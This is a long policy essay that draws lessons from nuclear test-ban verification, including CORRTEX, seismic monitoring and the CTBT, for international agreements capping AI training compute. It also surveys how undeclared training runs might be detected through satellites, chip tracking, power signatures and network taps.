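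The Nevada result was awkward for Washington because CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while American officials said the test had been clearly below it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of method the Americans had called unreliable, had measured the planned 140 kilotons. If 140 was right, CORRTEX was 11 to 16% too high. That error was well within its stated accuracy, so on-site instruments, like seismic ones, could make a lawful test look like a violation.

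The two governments then agreed on new verification protocols, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. It entered into force that December. In its report to Congress earlier that year, the Bush administration had dropped the charge of "likely" violations and referred only to what "past evidence suggested".

The experiment helped make ratification possible, but the scientific case for it is weaker. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once the Soviet test site was calibrated. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test, because somebody has to drill the hole and install the cable beforehand. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration promoted CORRTEX to delay a comprehensive ban. They were not neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine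 worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group involved in monitoring Soviet tests. But they quote a Pentagon official who had just left office and who described the same strategy, writing that time spent on methods irrelevant to a total ban made it easier to resist one.

Private scientists also contributed. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of known size so that the Americans could calibrate their readings, and one station recorded a ten-ton blast from 255 kilometres away. The American government had proposed a station at Obninsk, in the Soviet Union, in 1979, and Moscow had accepted, but Washington then withdrew the offer because of the export controls it imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

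### The Group of Scientific Experts

A much larger group, the Group of Scientific Experts, was meanwhile working on a system to monitor the whole world. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996) traces the group to a decision of 22 July 1976 by the conference's predecessor in Geneva. Governments sent the experts, so the talks were official. By the time of the group's second large trial, specialists from 32 countries had contributed, including China, India, Iran, Pakistan and the two superpowers.

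The Group's full name refers to "seismic events", not nuclear tests. Its members could work out which stations a network needed, what data they should send and how data centres should process it, while their governments disagreed about whether to ban nuclear testing. The members tested each part of the design in practice.

- **1984:** Stations exchanged Level I data, which are basic measurements such as a signal's arrival time and strength. They sent them over the World Meteorological Organization's network for weather data, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament. Console, in *The GSE Story*, notes that the Group's first design relied mainly on data of this kind.
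- **Second test:** In 1987 the Group agreed to a second large trial, which added Level II data, the complete recording of the ground's movement. A later report to the Conference on Disarmament gives the main purpose as testing methods and procedures. With complete recordings, analysts in another country can examine a suspicious signal for themselves.
- **1995:** The third test began full operation on 1 January. An early design combined about 20 arrays, which are groups of seismometers working together, with 30 single stations.

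By then governments were negotiating the treaty. The Soviet Union, France and the United States had stopped testing during 1991 and 1992, and talks on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. The mandate for the talks, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, required negotiators to take the Group's work into account. According to Ringdal (1996), seismology was the most developed of the four technologies in the planned monitoring system in large part because of the Group. The other three detect sound in the air, sound in the ocean and radioactive material. The system's prototype data centre had grown out of an American research centre that the Pentagon's research agency had funded since the 1980s.

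This is the clearest contribution any of the experts' talks made to a test-ban treaty. The 1958 experts had designed a network on paper on the basis of a single underground explosion, while the Group gave the negotiators a design it had already tried out. But the Group did not bring about the negotiations. It had been at work for nine years when the Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

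Daley thinks the Group is a limited model for AI because it was slow and because it worked within arms control institutions that already existed. Its seismologists were also improving a fairly stable kind of measurement. The relation between an explosion's size and its signal at a given site was the same in 1996 as in 1976.

### A treaty that is not in force

The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, after the Geneva conference failed to reach the consensus its rules required. The treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion anywhere. So far 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it.

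The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its annex, which had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated, have ratified it. Nine have not: India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified. Any one of the 44 can block the treaty, and governments that hold back often point to a rival that has not ratified either.

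The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 to 48. Opponents argued that very small tests might go undetected and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but President Putin withdrew the ratification in November 2023, saying that the United States had never ratified it.

The monitoring system is running anyway, with about 90% of its planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories in operation. It detected all six North Korean tests, the last in 2017. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) lists no country other than these three that has tested since China stopped in 1996. States have mostly complied with the treaty even though it is not yet in force.

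The organisation that runs the system says it can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere in the world. In many places it can detect smaller ones. Richards and Zavales put the detection limit of the network planned in 1994 at magnitude 3 to 3.5 for much of Eurasia and North America. If the published formulas still hold for such small explosions, magnitude 3.5 corresponds to about 50 tons in the hard rock at Balapan and 300 tons in Nevada.

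These figures assume that nobody tries to hide the explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that tests above 10 kilotons could not plausibly escape detection by a network outside the Soviet Union. Below one or two kilotons, it saw no convincing evidence that even a dense network inside the country could reliably identify a test muffled in a cavity. It considered a comprehensive ban adequately verifiable only if governments judged that its benefits outweighed the risk from such tests. Washington had left that political judgement to its scientists in 1958.

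### How small is zero?

The treaty bans nuclear explosions without defining them. A bomb of several kilotons clearly counts as one, but weapons laboratories also do experiments that are harder to classify. They use chemical explosives to compress plutonium and see how it behaves. In a subcritical experiment, too few neutrons go on to split further atoms, so the chain reaction dies out. With slightly more compression or plutonium, the reaction sustains itself and grows, and the experiment may release nuclear energy equal to a few kilograms of TNT, which is less than the chemical explosives release.

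Some of the nuclear powers wanted to keep such small tests to check that their weapons were safe. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* dates the breakthrough to 1995, when Britain and France dropped their proposal to allow safety tests and the United States and France committed themselves to "zero yield". The United States uses the term to rule out any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction but permit subcritical experiments. The distinction is clear in physics, but nobody can tell from another country whether an experiment stayed subcritical. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it.

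The dispute grew after 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would involve "noncritical explosions", which the treaty allows. Trump meanwhile claimed that Russia and China were testing secretly.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China denied the accusation. Another American official then cited a magnitude 2.75 signal that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded from the direction of the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. The treaty organisation confirmed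 that the station had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart, but said the data could not show what had caused them.

A rough calculation shows why. Nobody outside China has good constants for converting magnitude to yield at Lop Nur, but with those for Balapan, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tons of explosive packed tightly in rock. If a cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 10, the yield would be about 120 tons, and with a factor of 70 it would be about 1,500 tons. The same faint signal could therefore come from a blast of a few tons or from a well-hidden nuclear test. Inspectors might be able to find out which, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the power to send them comes from a treaty that is not on track to enter into force.

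## A cap on training compute: the most concrete AI prohibition proposed

The comprehensive test ban leaves "explosion" undefined, and governments still argue about how small an explosion counts. A treaty against dangerous AI would have a worse version of this problem, because nobody agrees on what makes a model dangerous. The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely be catastrophic. The draft forbids developing artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition in time to be useful, so the working rules cap the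 number of operations a developer may use to train a model.

### What the draft prohibits

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The draft sets a separate limit for post-training, and this limit also covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement.

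| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers. The draft therefore counts the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching formats.

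The ceiling was low even by 2025 standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the permitted amount of compute. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models.

Owners of more than 16 H100 chips (a common Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

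The draft also restricts research into methods that would bring general-purpose models closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute they need, as well as work on more efficient AI chips and on spreading a training run across many locations. Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

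The paper concedes that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, might leak secrets to inspectors, would cost industry and investors money, and could help authoritarian governments. It calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". There is no political will for the agreement yet. The paper also describes its thresholds as guesses, since nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

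### Why count operations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit training operations instead because a developer can calculate those beforehand. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about 48.9 billion parameters on each fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion fragments. At six operations per parameter per fragment, the training total is 6 × 4.89 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10¹³, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

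A developer can also stop a training run at any amount of compute it chooses. Weapon designers could not control yields as precisely, which is why the 150-kiloton limit came with a "whoops" clause.

Compute has also tracked capability fairly well. For *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the coding-model company Magic trained models at four scales, each roughly ten times the one before, and measured how well they predicted private code that was not in their training data. The error fell from 0.246 to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194. Training compute at the frontier has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

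But Magic used the same training method at all four scales. With a different method, the same number of operations can produce a very different model. Magic's third model, trained with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, predicted the private code as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, and Magic estimates that training it took about 50 times fewer operations. The draft agreement would have banned DeepSeek's run and allowed Magic's, subject to approval.

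### How a fixed cap loosens

A 150-kiloton explosion releases as much energy today as it did in 1974. Training operations are easier to count than kilotons for anyone with access to the computers, but the capability of a model trained with a given number of operations changes over time.

Estimates of how quickly this happens differ widely. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates in which it halves every six to eight months, about the same rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds much faster rates, 60-fold a year by one way of averaging the data and 16-fold by another. It forecasts about 20-fold over the following year.

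If the 20-fold figure is right, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every 2.8 months. After two years, a developer would need 20 × 20 = 400 times fewer operations for the same capability. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then permit a model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The table repeats the calculation for the other rates and shows how long it would take for the cap to permit a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

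| Efficiency gain per year | Halving time | What the cap permits after two years, in today's FLOP | Time until it permits today's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 years |
| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 years |

The cap could be lowered repeatedly to compensate, but at 20-fold a year it would have to fall to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP after two years, below the level at which the draft now requires any monitoring. Sixteen H100 chips, the most anyone could own without supervision, could do that much training in under two days. A home computer, which MIRI estimates is three to ten times slower than a single H100, would take three to ten months if it ran at full speed and had enough memory. Even at the slower rate they assume, Scher and colleagues say that consumer computers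 would eventually become dangerous and that it might be impossible to monitor them.

The faster rates probably overstate what would happen under a cap. They measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also points out that many improvements help little in small training runs but more in large ones. Developers who couldn't train large models would miss some of these gains.

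In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's published training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections, and trained small models using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, which is less than a doubling each year.

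The result is less encouraging for the research restrictions. Most of the gain came from data, and many people clean and select text for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The draft also controls data curation, but this work would be harder to confine to a small group of specialists than designing new algorithms.

### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A cap on training compute also misses the ability that a model gains by using more computation when it answers questions. Reasoning models do this by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

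Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The draft agreement would count the operations used for reinforcement learning, but not the operations the model uses to reason after training. Scher and colleagues mention OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that their approach could weaken, and say that controlling the use of models would require more invasive measures.

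### Limiting loss instead of compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by a different quantity, perplexity, and use it in shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about what comes next in a text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of four is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments of text. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

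According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Pachocki suggests that companies each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they have reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, responded by publishing his company's loss curve.

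A limit on loss would solve part of the drift problem, because it would still apply if a better method let a developer reach the same loss with a fiftieth of the compute. Loss is closer than compute to the yield of an explosion because it measures a result.

OpenAI's data suggest that drift could become a bigger problem for a compute cap. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

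Larger training runs also reduce loss, so this does not mean that a compute cap now loosens seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast decline may not last, but a fixed threshold would work poorly after even one such jump. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about the transformer, the design behind current language models. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2.

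Loss has its own weaknesses as a limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that scores depend on a developer's training data and how the developer splits text into fragments, which makes companies hard to compare. It also observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, so a limit on loss would hardly have affected it. Kaplan also stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

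More recent evidence also shows loss and capability changing differently. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices do not show the sudden change that appears in OpenAI's loss data. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs.

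Compute at least leaves physical traces, whereas an inspector could check a loss limit only by running the model on text its developer had never seen. Inspectors could use both measures, choosing which training runs to examine by their compute and using loss to tell when the compute threshold is out of date.

### What a cap would cost

The governments that signed the test bans gave up something that they did themselves and that had little civilian value. The main exception was Plowshare, the American programme of engineering explosions, which were hard to tell from weapons tests.

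A cap on training would mostly stop private companies from making products they hope to sell. The draft requires each government to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from training above the threshold. It allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but this brings back the Plowshare problem, because somebody would have to decide whether a large medical model had only medical uses.

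Companies could keep earning money from existing models, which would stay in use. They would lose the next, more capable generation and much of the advantage that large data centres give them in training. Magic spent about $4 million training its largest model, which took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a run at the draft's ceiling would cost about $2.5 million, which many small companies could afford. The draft would also hurt chip designers, because it restricts research on more efficient chips. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

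The loss would also be unequal between countries. Khrushchev rejected a partial test ban as long as it would have hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States. Washington could object to a training cap on similar grounds, because it would give up its lead over China, which Finke (2026) estimates at about seven months in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Other countries could catch up to the permitted level while American companies waited.

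Not all companies want to go as fast as possible, however. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A company loses less by slowing down if its competitors have to slow down too. That is a reason for a common limit, but such a limit would not compensate customers or investors for what they would give up.

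### When a limit should end

The harm a cap could do depends on how long it lasts. Finke examined the exit terms of major agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that would end the treaty once a stated goal was met. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. The Limited Test Ban Treaty likewise has a withdrawal clause but no end date. The lack of an end point is tolerable when a treaty bans something of little use, but an AI treaty without one could block valuable technology after it had become safe.

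Scher and colleagues would keep their restrictions for as long as necessary, potentially decades. They suggest lifting them once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI carefully. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice.

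Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit by four criteria, listed here in the order of importance he gives them:

1. **Accuracy:** whether the condition reflects a real fall in the risk.
2. **Sovereignty:** whether a government that changes its mind has a way out.
3. **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that someone has met the condition.
4. **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

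The criteria conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race ahead. Progress in safety research is a more accurate condition but is harder to judge. Governments could leave the decision to a council of experts, but they might not accept one that weighed the risks differently than they did. They could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone opposed to relaxing the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and a quiet period under restrictions would not show that more powerful models were safe.

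Finke therefore recommends that the parties accept a limit first and decide later on the conditions for relaxing it. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. He models this on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they accepted binding cuts, but his restrictions would apply from the start.

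He also recommends allowing withdrawal after four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took that long. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the members would have time to respond.

His plan relies on the strong assumption that governments would fear AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He supports this with a statement signed by leading AI figures, which is not good evidence of what governments believe. The deadline also gives a party that wants the cap to end a reason to reject every proposed condition. Scher and colleagues' proposal has the opposite problem, since the United States and China could each veto changes, and either could keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed.

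Rising training efficiency complicates both plans. Finke imagines relaxing the agreement by raising the cap in steps, but a fixed cap already loosens over time. Even at threefold a year, efficiency improves 243-fold in five years, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then permit training that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Finke accepts that a compute limit would not pause AI development. Governments that wanted a pause would have to keep lowering the cap for it to stay equally strict.

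### Whether buying time is enough

Supporters of a cap can reply that it doesn't need to work forever. MIRI describes the aim as "breathing room" for safety research and international cooperation. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase 25-fold in two years. A cap would prevent that increase even if it didn't slow improvements in training methods. With threefold efficiency gains a year, developers would have the equivalent of 9 times today's compute after two years, instead of 225 times. With 20-fold gains a year, they would have 400 times instead of 10,000.

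This is a good argument for a cap as a temporary measure. By the earlier calculation, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would delay models equivalent to today's 10²⁶ FLOP models by one to four years if nobody adjusted it. Lowering the cap and restricting research would extend the delay. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. The nuclear moratorium ended before seismologists had learned to identify underground tests reliably.

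The draft lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, and the body can test new models to see whether the thresholds are out of date. But an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it, which weakens the procedure. If they disagree, the old threshold returns, and it restricts AI development less as training becomes more efficient. Negotiators could instead set a threshold that falls on a fixed schedule unless both governments agree to stop it. They would still have to guess the rate, and a sudden gain in efficiency could make the schedule too slow.

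Existing models could shorten the remaining time. Scher and colleagues say that the world has to stop before it trains an AI that can do much of AI research, because such a model could find ways around hardware limits. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

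## Detecting an undeclared training run: what AI has in place of seismology

A training run sends out no signal like the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test, so a rival state has to look for the chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity they use. How much there is to find depends on where the agreement sets its threshold.

Proposed ceilings on training compute differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban training above a stated number of operations. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷.

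### The equipment a run needs

If a state wants to finish its run in 100 days, it has 8.64 million seconds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they average 40% of full speed. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²¹, operations in the 100 days. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts (1.2 kilowatts per chip), as much as 5,500 American homes.

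| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | American homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.35 megawatts | 320 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 35 megawatts | 32,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 350 megawatts | 320,000 |

The largest training run needs an industrial site with the electricity supply of a city, but the smallest would fit in an ordinary server room. It would also fit in three 12-metre containers, since each can hold 100 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

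A state willing to wait could use fewer chips and less power. Spread over a year, the 10²⁶ run needs about 7,900 chips and 9.5 megawatts. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so after two years the 100-day version would need 14 megawatts instead of 35.

A state could also divide the work between distant sites. Developers already train some models across several data centres, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a government could probably spread a run much more widely at an acceptable cost. The 10²⁷ run could then take place at 58 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, which is normal for a data centre.

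### What satellites can find

Satellite imagery is the closest AI equivalent to a seismometer outside the testing country, because a state can collect it without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes sites of 50 to 100 megawatts or more as very large halls with flat, pale roofs, surrounded by electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with big circular fans. A series of images also shows the pace of construction, which did not always match the companies' announcements at the study's two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis.

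Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because a data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled systems, which look out of place next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 megawatts, the cooling looks like the air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

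The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study that used software to examine satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. On this evidence, a 10²⁶ run at a single site would probably be visible if the state did not try to hide it, while a 10²⁴ run would go unnoticed among the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberate concealment could hide even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

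Satellite images also cannot show how many chips are in a building or what they are doing. Most AI chips can train new models or run finished ones for users, which is called inference, and the building looks the same either way. Seismologists also had to identify the events they detected, and they eventually found a difference between explosions and earthquakes that they could measure from another continent. Nobody has found such a difference between training and inference. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published in Oxford in July 2025, concludes that states cannot reliably learn from outside what a rival's computers are working on.

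### Counting chips

The main alternative to searching for buildings is to track the chips, which very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Under an agreement, inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre, where they would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Inspectors would need permission to enter, but no new technology. Monitoring would be easier if owners of small numbers of chips moved them into a few large centres, as the draft agreement requires.

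Tracking chips also intrudes less on computing unrelated to AI. AI uses less than a fifth of data centres' power, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and some of the rest goes to classified government networks that no state would want foreigners to inspect.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines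 checks on the location, owner and use of exported chips that the United States could introduce in about a year, and notes that the same checks could help to monitor an international agreement.

The chips that already exist are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They expect that researchers could trace most of the rest with more work, leaving about a million untraced. If all of those were as fast as an H100, they would be enough for three 10²⁷ FLOP training runs at once.

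Even a very good chip register would not rule out small undeclared runs. An error of 1% would be about 200,000 chips. In 100 days, that many chips could not complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but they could complete seven runs of 10²⁶ or 700 of 10²⁴.

Experience with American export controls shows that errors of this size are realistic. Epoch AI describes an indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. It also cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests a Singaporean cloud company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. A treaty would have inspectors, which the export controls lack, but it would also give governments a reason to hide chips before the first count.

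Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also limit computing speed, one at 10¹⁹ operations a second (about 10,000 H100s) and the other at 10²⁰ (about 100,000). Inspectors could check such a limit by counting chips, without finding out how anyone had used them.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Verifying a limit on training runs requires more than finding data centres, because an undeclared run could take place in a known one. The owner would have to keep a register of what its chips had done. A UN brief on frontier AI (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification, so inspectors would have to check the register and add up the hours it left unexplained.

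In 100 days, the data centre with 29,000 chips provides about 70 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 99% of them, the remaining 1% is far too little for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but just enough for one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

#### Power meters

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, drawing less power during the exchange. This happens about once a second, so a meter on the building's supply cable records a regular rise and fall in power. Inference has no such rhythm because users' requests constantly change the mix of work. Inspectors could use such a meter without having to trust the owner's chips or staff.

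Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of data centres and wrote software that follows the rhythm of training even when it drifts. From five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of the eight disguises they tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If inspectors ran the full-day check every day at 100 data centres, they would have about 37 false alarms a year. The experts of 1958 expected 20 to 100 unexplained earthquakes a year.

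In small training experiments, the disguise also took 93 to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. If the same were true of a 10²⁶ run, the state would need between 56,000 and 106,000 chips instead of 29,000, and satellites would be more likely to find the site.

These results are promising, but they come from simulated power readings. The method works only when the chips train in step, and other equipment with a similar cycle would cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues cite an earlier test that used power and activity counters on the chips. Its accuracy fell from 98% to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the testers disguised them.

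#### Network taps and re-running

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would calculate a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. Inspectors would keep the hashes and later pick some at random. The owner, who would keep the data, would then have to produce the matching data for a check.

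This requires few checks. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

To check the records, someone has to rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. Neither government would want to send its data to the other's computers, so they would need a data centre they both trusted, perhaps in a neutral country. Both would need to be confident that none of its chip suppliers had built in a hidden weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this could take years of collaboration. Running the same AI work twice may also give slightly different results, which leaves a cheat some room to hide things.

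Network taps at the edge of a data centre would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out, though they would not stop the training run itself.

#### Records and limits built into the hardware

Chips could also keep secure records of their own activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 report mainly by researchers at RAND, suggests that such records could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But both governments would have to trust the chips, and China might not trust chips designed by an American company. Many existing chips are also too insecure for this and might have to be replaced.

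Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside, without looking at the owner's code. On the earlier assumptions, one such group would need 62 years to complete a 10²⁶ run. It could complete a 10²⁴ run in 226 days, so the groups would have to be much smaller at the lower threshold.

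### How ready the methods are

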